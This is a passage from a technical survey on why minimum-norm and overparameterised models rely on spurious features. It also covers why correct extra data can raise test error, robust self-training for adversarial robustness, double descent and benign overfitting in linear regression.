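Suppose each input u has D features and squared length close to D. A hidden unit computes φ(vᵀu), where v is a random vector and φ is a nonlinear function with average output zero. We can split φ into a linear part with slope μ₁ and a nonlinear remainder with variance μ². For two different inputs u and u′, which are nearly at right angles in high dimensions, the product of a unit's outputs averages about μ₁²uᵀu′/D over the units. For an input paired with itself, the average is about μ₁² + μ², because the nonlinear remainder also contributes.

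If the matrix U has the training inputs as its rows, the matrix of these averages is therefore close to (μ₁²/D)UUᵀ + μ²I. Putting it into the ridge formula gives the same predictions as linear ridge regression with penalty

D(λ + μ²)/μ₁²,

where λ is the penalty on the last layer, scaled for the number of hidden units. Even with λ = 0, the penalty is Dμ²/μ₁². The nonlinear remainders act like a separate noise feature for each training example, so the network can fit every target perfectly while its predictions on new inputs are those of a penalised linear model.

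This penalty depends on φ. It is about 0.07D for the hyperbolic tangent and 0.36D for ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) after subtracting ReLU's average output. In the example with many pairs and α = 0.8, a large ReLU model with no explicit penalty has C ≈ 0.18 when there are twice as many examples as input features, and C ≈ 0.06 when there are ten times as many. A linear model without a penalty would have zero reliance on average in both cases.

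### Memorising the minority

Two papers from 2020 had already connected small weights with spurious features in classification. Sagawa and colleagues studied the effect of model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. During training, they gave more weight to examples from minority groups, a standard method for improving accuracy on those groups.

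On CelebA, where hair color is correlated with gender, the task was to tell blonde from non-blonde hair. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group, but networks large enough to reach zero training error misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, a random features model with 90 features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the models with zero training error had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell with model size on both data sets.

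Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. Their linear version has one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. Each training example has its own pattern of noise, nearly at right angles to the others, so the model can memorise an example by using its noise to correct the score, with little effect on the rest. Each correction adds to the squared length of the weights, which the max-margin classifier minimises, so it tends to avoid memorising.

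Suppose the spurious feature is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of the examples, while the core feature is the label plus noise with variance 1. With a weight of 0.8 on the spurious feature alone, the majority examples fall short of the required score of 1 by 0.2, and the minority examples by 1.8. The cost of a correction is proportional to the square of the shortfall, which averages 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. With the core feature alone, the best weight leaves an average of about 0.46, because many examples in every group are noisy. The spurious feature is cheaper. If the majority share is 80%, however, the spurious feature costs 0.64 and the core feature is cheaper. (The actual max-margin classifier can use both.)

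Their Theorem 1 proves this effect for an extreme case where at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples belong to the majority and the spurious feature has very little noise. The worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features, but a model trained with more weight on the minority can keep it below one quarter when there are none.

Giving minority examples more weight doesn't change the max-margin classifier, because its constraints on each example stay the same, but deleting majority examples does. Sagawa and colleagues reduced every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model, trained on all the data, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%, respectively.

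Later studies support the role of group balance more than a general effect of model size. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), retraining the last layer on held-out data doesn't improve on ordinary training when the held-out data have the same group balance as the training data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared model sizes on seven data sets. Larger models were usually slightly better overall, but size had no consistent effect on the most disadvantaged group. This result doesn't contradict the memorisation account, which predicts harm only when the majority is large and the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature.

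### When the core feature is enough

When the core feature is noisy, a model can predict better by also using the spurious one. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, rule out this benefit by considering tasks where the core features predict the label perfectly. They also assume that the spurious feature is independent of the core features within each class.

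In the simplest example, the core feature equals the label, and the spurious feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches it. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, however strong the correlation, as long as the training set contains some minority examples, where the spurious feature and the label differ. Any weight on the spurious feature would lower the score of either the majority or the minority group, and the core weight would have to grow to compensate.

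Real data differ because some examples are harder to fit than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm of the max-margin classifier on handwritten digits grows with the number of training examples. Fitting the few minority examples with the core features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole data set, a difference in norms they call a geometric skew. As a result, using the spurious feature for the majority can reduce the classifier's overall norm.

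Suppose the core feature equals half the label in the majority and the full label in the minority. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 2, with squared length 4. The max-margin classifier has a core weight of 4/3 and a spurious weight of 1/3, with squared length 17/9, or about 1.9. Both groups still get the required score of 1. But if the spurious feature of a majority example changes sign at test time, the example's score falls from 1 to 1/3.

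Their Theorem 1 bounds the spurious weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, where r is the norm needed to fit the minority with the core features, divided by the norm needed to fit all the data. The lower bound is 0.8 at r = 0.01 but is uninformative once r reaches ¼. The upper bound is only 0.11 at r = 0.9.

The spurious feature can also get weight because training stops too early. In the example where the core feature equals the label, gradient descent first moves the weights according to each feature's average correlation with the label, so the spurious feature gains weight too. The gradients shrink as the loss falls, and the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight declines only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time.

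To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started from data in which every image appeared once with a matching spurious feature and once with an opposite one. They then duplicated the examples with the matching feature until there were ten for every example with the opposite one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, but neural networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature.

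### Regularisation and more data

In all three accounts, a preference for small weights can lead a model to use a spurious feature even when the core features are available. The accounts differ on the effect of a stronger penalty. In Bombari and Mondelli's account, the penalty creates the average reliance on the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty lowered the worst-group error of their large models but raised the average error.

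The training methods explain much of this difference. A strong enough penalty prevents a large classifier from fitting every example, so giving more weight to the minority of examples that contradict the correlation starts to affect the result. Bombari and Mondelli's regression has no such weighting, and its examples are not divided into a majority that supports the correlation and a minority that contradicts it.

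More data also affects the two models differently. In the regression model with a fixed penalty, κ falls roughly as 1/n, and the average reliance goes to zero. In the memorisation example, the squared norm needed to fit the data with either feature grows in proportion to the number of examples, so more data with the same mix of groups doesn't change which feature needs the smaller norm. Adding minority examples or removing majority ones does change this.

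These theories all take the features as given, but a neural network normally learns them during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network that has to learn whether two inputs have the same sign, which no linear function can determine. When another input is linearly correlated with the label, the usual number of examples is no longer enough to learn the rule.

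## Correct extra data that raises the error, and a repair

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding a training example with the correct target can raise the test error of the minimum-norm fit, even when the data contain no noise. This is surprising because the new example rules out some of the perfect fits, but never the true weights.

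The goal was to explain why adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Pixel changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training searches for such changes to the training images and trains the classifier on the changed images with their original labels, which makes it better at resisting these changes.

Earlier explanations for the drop in accuracy were that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, or that the model is not flexible enough to represent one that is. In either case the drop would persist with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues object that people classify both kinds of image correctly, and that neural networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. They also found that the drop shrank as they trained on more labelled images from CIFAR-10, which suggests a shortage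 of data is at least part of the cause.

### One added example

Suppose the true weights are [3,0,θ₃] and the only training input is [0,0,1]. The minimum-norm fit is [0,0,θ₃]. Its second weight is correct only because the true value is zero.

Adding the input [1,1,0] with its correct target, 3, forces the first two weights to add up to 3, and the minimum-norm fit sets both to 1.5. The error in the first weight falls from 3 to 1.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 1.5. If the features are uncorrelated in the test data and the first two have mean squares λ₁ and λ₂, the test error changes from 9λ₁ to 2.25λ₁ + 2.25λ₂. It rises exactly when λ₂ > 3λ₁.

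| λ₁ | λ₂ | Test error before | Test error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 24.75 |

For other true weights, Raghunathan and colleagues give the condition λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂). The condition is correct if θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, but the inequality must be reversed if the sum is negative.

Averaged over the Gaussian prior behind the minimum-norm fit, correct extra data never raise the test error, and here the new example halves it for any λ₁ and λ₂. But when λ₂ = 10λ₁, the error still rises for about a third of the true weights drawn from that prior.

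### Errors that used to cancel

Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues gives the change in error for any number of added examples. Let Π₊ be the projection onto the directions seen after the addition. The part of the true weights that training originally missed, (I − Π)θ∗, is the sum of two vectors at right angles:

v = (Π₊ − Π)θ∗ and w = (I − Π₊)θ∗.

The new examples reveal v, while w remains unseen. (This w is a vector, unlike the weight on a spurious feature in earlier sections.) The test error is (v + w)ᵀΣ(v + w) before the addition and wᵀΣw after it, so

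error before − error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative if vᵀz and wᵀz tend to have opposite signs on the test inputs. In that case, the errors from v and w partly cancelled before the new examples were added. The new examples remove the error from v, so nothing offsets the error from w.

In the example, v = [1.5,1.5,0] and w = [1.5,−1.5,0]. On the test input [0,1,0], they contribute errors of 1.5 and −1.5, which cancel, so the original fit is right. The extra data remove v's contribution and leave an error of −1.5. On [1,0,0], both contribute 1.5, so adding the data halves the error from 3 to 1.5. Whether the extra data help overall depends on how much each feature varies in the test data.

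### When extra data are safe

The formula leads to three cases in which extra data can't raise the error.

If Σ is the identity, the second term is 2wᵀv, which is zero because v and w are orthogonal. The minimum-norm rule and the test error then weight every direction equally. Raghunathan and colleagues call this the right inductive bias, and they attribute any increase in error to a mismatch between the rule's weighting and the test error's.

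If the training and added inputs together span the whole space, nothing remains unseen. Then w = 0 and the test error is zero.

The third case adds a single example, and v is a multiple of the unseen part of the new input. If that part is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, then Σv = λv, and the second term is again zero.

The paper's main text states the third case for a new input that is an eigenvector, but this condition is not enough if the training data already cover part of that input. For example, let the test features be uncorrelated with mean squares 1, 9 and 1, the true weights be [2,0,−2], and the only training input be [1,1,1], with target 0. The minimum-norm fit is [0,0,0], with a test error of 8. Adding the eigenvector [1,0,0] with target 2 changes the fit to [2,−1,−1] and raises the error to 10. The appendix correctly applies the condition to the part of the new input that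 the training data don't cover.

The appendix also shows that no single added example can raise the error if the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most twice the smallest and the missed part of the true weights is an eigenvector of Σ, as [3,0,0] is in the first example. The factor of two can't be relaxed much, because adding [1,3,0] instead of [1,1,0] makes the first two weights 0.3 and 0.9, which raises the error once λ₂ exceeds about 2.1λ₁.

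### The staircase

Raghunathan and colleagues also give an example with curves. The input is a position on a line, usually a whole number but sometimes slightly more, and the target is the position rounded down, so the true function looks like a staircase. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The fit is the curve through the training points that bends least, as measured by its squared second derivative. Theorem 1 applies after a change of coordinates because a spline is linear in its weights and the bending penalty is quadratic.

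In one version there are ten stairs and the training positions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A straight line fits these points with no bending. It is also exactly right at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and off by only 0.5 halfway along each stair.

Adding the position 4.5 with its correct target, 4, forces the curve to level off after 4. Beyond 4.5, the curve bends least by continuing in a straight line, which has a slope of about −0.18. The prediction at position 9 falls from 9, the right answer, to about 3.2. Adding 2.5 or 3.5 also raises the error, but adding more whole numbers doesn't, because they lie on the original line.

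The halfway point gives local information about the shape of one stair, but fitting it changes the whole curve. In the test covariance, slow waves across the whole range have large eigenvalues and rapid local waves have small ones, so an error along a slow wave adds more to the test error than an equal error along a rapid one. The new point involves both kinds of wave, so fitting the local detail also adds error along a slow wave.

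This damage has no upper limit. Theorem 3 covers longer and longer staircases whose upper half rarely appears in the data. Adding the whole flat top of every stair in the training set multiplies the error by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of stairs, while the error of the original fit goes to zero.

Extra data can raise the error by a large amount only if the true function is complicated. According to Proposition 1, the true weights must have a larger norm than the original fit, by an amount that grows with the increase in error. The staircase meets this condition because a straight line predicts most of the data well but misses all of the stairs.

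### Robust self-training

The safe case with Σ = I suggests choosing among the perfect fits with a distance that weights each direction as the test error does. This requires Σ, which we can estimate from unlabelled inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues show that robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019 to improve robustness, makes this choice implicitly.

The method first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then trains a second, robust model on both the true labels and these pseudo-labels.

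In the linear version, the second model must fit the labelled data exactly, and its predictions must not change under any allowed change to an input. Among the weights that satisfy these constraints, it has those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the first model's. If θ₁ now denotes the first model's weight vector, the average squared difference is

(θ − θ₁)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₁).

The same procedure works with any correct added examples in place of the robustness constraints. In the three-feature example with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the first model has weights [0,0] on the first two features. The second model minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂² subject to θ₁ + θ₂ = 3, where θ₁ and θ₂ are again single weights.

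| Fit | First two weights | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original minimum-norm fit | [0,0] | 9 |
| Minimum-norm fit with the added example | [1.5,1.5] | 24.75 |
| Self-trained fit with the added example | [2.73,0.27] | 0.82 |

Theorem 2 states that the self-trained model has test error no higher than the first model's, and robust error equal to its own ordinary error. The first model can be any perfect fit to the labelled data, not just the minimum-norm one.

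The first claim follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The true weights satisfy all the constraints, since the targets contain no noise and the allowed changes don't affect them. The weights that satisfy the constraints form a flat set (a point, line, plane and so on), and the self-trained model is the point in it closest to the first model. If we measure squared distance with Σ, then

error of the first model = squared distance moved + error of the self-trained model.

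In the example this is 9 = 8.18 + 0.82. The second claim holds because an allowed change to the input changes neither the prediction nor the target, so the worst-case error is no higher than the ordinary error.

The guarantee requires unlabelled inputs that resemble the test inputs, and enough of them to estimate Σ accurately. If the two variances in the example were swapped in the unlabelled inputs, to 10 and 1, the self-trained weights would be [0.27, 2.73] and the test error would be about 82, far higher than without self-training.

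### Copying the full model without its spurious feature

Khani and Liang use the same method to remove a spurious feature while keeping the full model's predictions. The full model uses both z and s to label m unlabelled inputs. A second model, which uses only z, is then the minimum-norm fit to the true labels and pseudo-labels together.

According to their Proposition 4, its weights are

Πθ∗ + ŵ(I − Π)β∗,

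which are the effective weights of the full model. The two models make the same predictions whenever s = β∗ᵀz, but the second never reads s.

The proof uses the fact that the full model's pseudo-labels are exactly linear in z, with the effective weights as coefficients. If the unlabelled inputs include d linearly independent ones, only those weights can fit all the pseudo-labels. With fewer, the second model matches the full model only in the directions that the unlabelled inputs cover, and its weights in the remaining directions are zero.

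In the two-feature example with training input [1,0] and β∗ = [1,α], one unlabelled input is enough. The input [0,1] has spurious feature α, so the full model labels it α. Fitting this example together with the original one gives the weights [2,α].

At α = 2, the repaired weights are the true weights. On equal numbers of the inputs [1,0] and [0,1], the repaired model therefore has zero ordinary error and zero robust error, while the full model has zero ordinary error but a robust error of 14.2. At α = 5, however, the repaired weights are [2,5], and the average error on these inputs is 4.5, compared with 2 for the core model.

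The repair therefore copies the full model's assumption about the unseen directions, whether it is right or wrong. The pseudo-labels contain no new information about the target. The unlabelled data do contain new information about β∗, but it is still only an assumption that the target follows s in the unseen directions. If the full model performs badly on a group, its copy will perform just as badly on that group. Theorem 2 has the same limitation, since it only compares the new model with the one that supplied the labels.

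Before using this repair, it would be sensible to compare the full and core models on labelled examples from the groups that matter. If the core model does better, there is no reason to copy the full one.

### What the repair did in trained classifiers

Khani and Liang tested the repair on the three data sets from their earlier comparison, with 50,000 unlabelled examples each for Double-MNIST and CelebA. The repaired core model reached an average accuracy of 92.7% on Double-MNIST, 83.2% on CelebA and 89.6% on toxic comments. On Double-MNIST, the repair recovered all of the accuracy lost by removing the feature. It recovered about 70% of the loss on CelebA and about half on toxic comments.

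The results by group do not match the theory, which predicts that the repaired and full models behave identically. For people who wear only earrings, the repaired model's accuracy was 58.7%, close to the core model's 59.1% and far above the full model's 33.3%. For people with both earrings and lipstick, the repaired model scored 85.2%, much closer to the core model than to the full model. On Double-MNIST pairs with different digits, it scored 56.7%, between the full model's 53.4% and the core model's 64.1%. The repaired model's gaps between groups were therefore smaller than the full model's, especially on CelebA.

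One likely reason is that a network can copy the full model's use of s only if s is predictable from the remaining input. The right-hand digit is easy to read from a Double-MNIST image, but earrings may be small, blurred or hidden by hair.

This makes the CelebA result weaker evidence for the mechanism. If the repaired model barely copied the reliance on earrings, its higher average accuracy may come mostly from something else, such as training on 50,000 more photographs. Training a core model on its own pseudo-labels would separate the two explanations, but Khani and Liang don't report doing this.

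### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. Robust accuracy here means accuracy when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
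| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust consistency training | Yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Self-training improved adversarial training on both measures. Robust consistency training uses the same unlabelled images but only requires predictions on them to be stable, not to match an ordinary model's labels. Its standard accuracy was 8.6 points lower than self-training's, which supports the idea that matching those labels protects accuracy on unchanged images.

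But the tradeoff remained. On unchanged images, robust self-training was 3.4 points less accurate than standard training and 4.6 points less accurate than standard self-training. The second comparison is fairer because both methods used the unlabelled images. With a smaller network and smaller pixel changes (up to 2/255), robust self-training reached 95.2% accuracy, against 94.6% for standard training and 92.7% for adversarial training.

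The method also helped where there was no tradeoff to repair. For rotated and shifted images, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it further to 95.8%.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

These numbers are now history. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack, the best entry as of April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a standard accuracy of 93.7%. It comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still gives it as the state of the art. (A variant of the same model scores 75.3% on AutoAttack, but only 73.1% against an attack adapted to it.)

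These results still depend on extra data, but most of the images now come from generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images, and all top ten entries on RobustBench rely on generated data. The best entry that lists neither extra nor generated images has a robust accuracy of 58.1%. But *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that the top models for resistance to random corruptions use only rule-based changes to the training images.

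In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained the same network on 1 million and on 20 million generated images. Robust accuracy was about 64% with the smaller set and 67.3% with the larger, and standard accuracy was 91.4% and 92.4%, although the larger run also trained for longer. The rise in both measures fits the view that much of the tradeoff between them comes from limited data.

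Robust models still lose some accuracy on unchanged images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% on these images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Across all 98 robust models, the average gap was 12.0 points against the best ordinary model, but 7.6 against ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

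More data alone probably won't close the gap in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their best model. They had three people and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that fooled this model. They judged that 727 of them no longer clearly showed the original object. Theorem 2 assumes that the allowed changes never affect the right answer, which is evidently false for some images at this attack strength.

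Generated images also differ from the unlabelled photographs in the 2020 experiments, which were new observations of the world. According to Huang and colleagues, the leading recipe trains its image generator without additional real data, so any information its images contain about unseen directions must come from the original images or the generator's assumptions. The gains in robust accuracy suggest that these assumptions suit photographs better than those of a classifier trained on the original images alone.

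## Many random features, and a change in the test inputs

Most examples so far have had a few features and hand-picked training inputs. Real data sets can have thousands of features, and nobody chooses which directions the training inputs miss. If those directions are random, the average error from setting the weights along them to zero has a simple formula.

Suppose n training examples each have d > n features, all independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1. The test inputs have the same distribution, so Σ = I and the test error is ‖(I − Π)θ∗‖², the squared length of the missed part of the true weights.

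The training inputs have no preferred orientation, so the expected value of ‖Πθ∗‖² depends only on the length of θ∗. We can find it by averaging over the d coordinate directions. For a vector of length 1 along coordinate i, the squared length after projection is the ith diagonal entry of Π. These entries add up to n, the number of dimensions Π projects onto, so their average is n/d. Therefore

expected test error = (1 − n/d)‖θ∗‖².

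In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) use this rotation argument and prove the same limit for many non-Gaussian features when n and d are large.

With 200 examples and 1,000 features, the fit loses an average of 80% of the squared signal, ‖θ∗‖², by guessing zero in the directions the training data never show. This share varies little between training sets, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. The average loss is the same for every θ∗ of a given length, whatever its direction.

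The 80% has two parts. On average the fitted weights are a fifth of the true ones, and this shrinkage accounts for (1 − 0.2)² = 64%. The other 16% comes from weight the fit places at right angles to θ∗. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* splits the error the same way for other norms.

### Noise in the targets

Now suppose the training targets are Y = Zθ∗ + e, where the entries of e are independent noise with variance σ². The minimum-norm fit becomes

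θ̂ = Πθ∗ + Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹e.

The noise term lies in the seen directions, at right angles to the missed part of θ∗, so the two squared errors add. The noise term's expected squared length is σ² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (ZZᵀ)⁻¹.

The ith diagonal entry is 1/D², where D is the distance from the ith training input to the span of the others. To fit one example's noise without changing the predictions for the other examples, the weights have to move along the part of its input that is orthogonal to the other inputs. This part has length D, and the smaller D is, the further the weights have to move.

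The other n − 1 inputs leave d − n + 1 dimensions free, so D² is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians. The mean of 1/D² is then 1/(d − n − 1), and adding up the n entries gives

added error = σ²n/(d − n − 1).

With n = 200 and d = 1,000, this is 200σ²/799, or about 0.25σ². The total error is then about 0.8‖θ∗‖² + 0.25σ², while a model that always predicts zero has error ‖θ∗‖². The minimum-norm fit therefore has lower error than predicting zero only if ‖θ∗‖² is more than about 1.25σ².

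### The peak and the second descent

The two terms move in opposite directions as d grows. The table shows them for 200 examples with σ² = 1 and ‖θ∗‖² = 4. With fewer features than examples, ordinary least squares loses no signal, and the noise adds σ²d/(n − d − 1). The last column gives the large-sample error of ridge regression with the best penalty, λ = σ²d/‖θ∗‖².

| Features d | Signal lost | Noise added | Total error | Best ridge fit |
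| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| 180 | 0 | 9.47 | 9.47 | 1.40 |
| 200 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1.56 |
| 220 | 0.36 | 10.53 | 10.89 | 1.71 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 3.01 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.20 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| 10,000 | 3.92 | 0.02 | 3.94 | 3.94 |

The peak near d = n comes entirely from noise. With 200 examples and 200 features, each training input typically has only a short part outside the span of the others, so fitting the noise requires very large weights. Adding features lengthens that part, so the error falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent because in many models the error also falls before rising to the peak.

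Hastie and colleagues show that the second descent ends when d/n reaches s/(s − 1), where s = ‖θ∗‖/σ. Here s = 2, so the descent reaches its lowest point at 400 features. After that, the loss of signal dominates, and the error approaches 4, which is the error of predicting zero. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak.

In the table, the extra features don't help explain the target, since ‖θ∗‖² is the same in every row. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) analyses a case where they do help. The target depends on D features, but the model uses only d of them, chosen at random. The features left out act as additional noise.

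In one of their examples, D = 100, n = 40, ‖θ∗‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Their formula gives an expected squared error, including the noise in the test targets, of 1.04 with no features, about 25 with 42 features, 0.89 with 80 and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model has the lowest error, even though it has two and a half times as many weights as examples.

The result depends on choosing the features at random. Belkin and colleagues also consider a model that adds features in order of importance, with squared true weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their formula then gives a minimum error of 0.12, with 14 features. So in this setting, using every feature is a good policy if nobody knows which ones matter, but it gives a much higher error than using only the most important ones.

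*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to at least three decades before the 2019 paper that made it well known in machine learning. It also shows the effect in a linear model and in ResNet-18, an image network.

### Benign overfitting

With equal variances, the minimum-norm fit can't keep both errors small, because diluting the noise takes many more features than examples, and with that many features the fit loses nearly all of the signal. Both errors can be small when the variances differ. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) work out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* when a minimum-norm fit to noisy targets predicts almost as well as the true weights.

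The favourable case has a few directions with large variance, which carry the signal, and very many with small variance. For example, take 200 training examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 10,000 with variance 0.001. The small directions add about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 to the squared length of each input. They also differ so much between inputs that these parts are nearly at right angles to each other. If Z₁ contains the 10 large features, then

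ZZᵀ ≈ Z₁Z₁ᵀ + 10·I.

This is the matrix in the formula for ridge regression on the 10 large features, with λ = 10. The small directions therefore act as a ridge penalty, even though the fit has no explicit one. The fit keeps about 200/(200 + 10) = 95% of each large weight, and the resulting error is 0.2% of the squared signal. The nonlinear part of a random features model also acts as a ridge penalty.

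The noise also adds little test error. Ridge regression on 10 features with 200 examples adds about 0.045σ². The model fits the rest of the noise using the small directions, where each training input has its own pattern. A new input is nearly at right angles to all of these patterns, so fitting this noise adds only about 0.02σ². The model fits every noisy target exactly, but its error on new inputs is about 0.065σ² plus that 0.2%.

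The fit recovers much less of the signal in the small directions, only about 2% of a true weight in one of them in this example. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, conclude that the fit doesn't estimate these weights at all, and that all the signal there becomes error. Zero is a good guess for these weights only if their true values contribute little to the target.

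Bartlett and colleagues state the conditions with two measures of effective rank. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions. Leaving out the k largest, they define

r_k = (sum of the remaining vᵢ) / v_{k+1},

R_k = (sum of the remaining vᵢ)² / (sum of the remaining vᵢ²).

The effective ranks r₀ and R₀ both measure how many directions share the remaining variance. If m directions have equal variance, both equal m. For the variances 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, r₀ = 8/4 = 2 and R₀ = 64/20 = 3.2. Both are below 5 because one direction has half of the total variance. According to *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023), a large effective rank makes it possible to spread the cost of overfitting evenly over many directions.

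Let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The error from noise is then, up to constant factors,

σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

The term k/n is the usual error from estimating k weights from n examples, and n/R_k is the error from the noise in the small directions. In the example, these terms are 0.05 and 0.02. If k is not well below n, the expected error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

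The fit keeps the signal only if r₀ is small compared with n, so that the implicit penalty is weak. In the example, r₀ is 20, a tenth of n. With 1,000 equal-variance features and 200 examples, r₀ is 1,000, and the fit loses most of the signal.

These conditions are hard to meet together, because the small variances must be numerous and similar but have a small sum. With infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, few patterns of variance meet them. Among variances proportional to 1/(iᵃ(ln(i+1))ᵇ), where i numbers the directions, only those with a = 1 and b > 1 do. The conditions are easier to meet when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than n. Even if the original variances fall exponentially, adding a little independent noise to every input feature can make overfitting benign, provided the noise's total variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

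A similar pattern arises when every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, so each new feature adds information about them. Hastie and colleagues found that the error of the minimum-norm fit can keep falling as the number of such features grows, and that the best ridge penalty approaches zero. Tsigler and Bartlett show that the best penalty can even be negative when a few directions have large variances, many others have small, roughly equal variances, and the signal is strong compared with the noise. The low-variance directions already act as a ridge penalty, and a negative λ cancels part of it.

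### When a longer fit is better

If the minimum-norm fit shrinks the signal too much, a simpler remedy is to multiply all its weights by a factor c > 1. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, studies when this lowers the test error. The error is a quadratic function of c, and its lowest point is at

c = E[θ̂ᵀΣθ∗] / E[θ̂ᵀΣθ̂],

where the averages are over training sets.

With noiseless targets and equal-variance features, the best factor is 1. Then θ̂ = Πθ∗ and Σ = I, so the numerator is θ∗ᵀΠθ∗ and the denominator is θ∗ᵀΠΠθ∗. These are equal because Π is a projection. The fit with 200 examples and 1,000 features has only a fifth of the true squared length, but lengthening it would add error to the seen part, which is already right, and would not improve the unseen part. Noise in the targets increases only the denominator, which brings the best factor below 1. With ‖θ∗‖² = 4 and σ² = 1,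 it is about 0.76.

Unequal variances can push the factor above 1. Suppose there are two features and one training input, which is [3,1], [3,−1], [−3,1] or [−3,−1] with equal probability. Test inputs have the same distribution, and the true weights are [1,0]. The minimum-norm fit is then [0.9, 0.3] or [0.9, −0.3], depending on whether the two features have the same sign. The best factor is

c = (9 × 0.9) / (9 × 0.81 + 0.09) = 8.1/7.38 ≈ 1.10,

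which lowers the average squared error from 0.18 to 0.11. Lengthening brings the first weight close to 1. It also makes the second weight slightly worse, but that feature varies much less. The longer model no longer fits the training example exactly.

If the true weights are [0,1] instead, the best factor is only 0.12. The fit then puts most of its weight on the irrelevant high-variance feature, and its error of 1.62 is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero.

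Freeman's general condition makes the same distinction. He scales the problem so that the variances average 1 and θ∗ᵀΣθ∗ = 1, and lets d grow faster than n. If the noise variance is σ² and the largest variance is at most d/(32n), a factor above 1 helps for large n when

θ∗ᵀΣ²θ∗ > (1 + σ²)tr(Σ²)/d.

(A further technical condition excludes extremely small variances.) Without noise, the inequality requires the true weights to be more aligned with high-variance directions than a random vector would be. With equal variances and no noise, the two sides are equal, consistent with a best factor of 1.

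The gain can be large when the strongest directions have variances of order d/n and carry a substantial part of the signal. If noise has little effect, the best factor is then approximately

c ≈ dθ∗ᵀΣ²θ∗ / (nθ∗ᵀΣ³θ∗).

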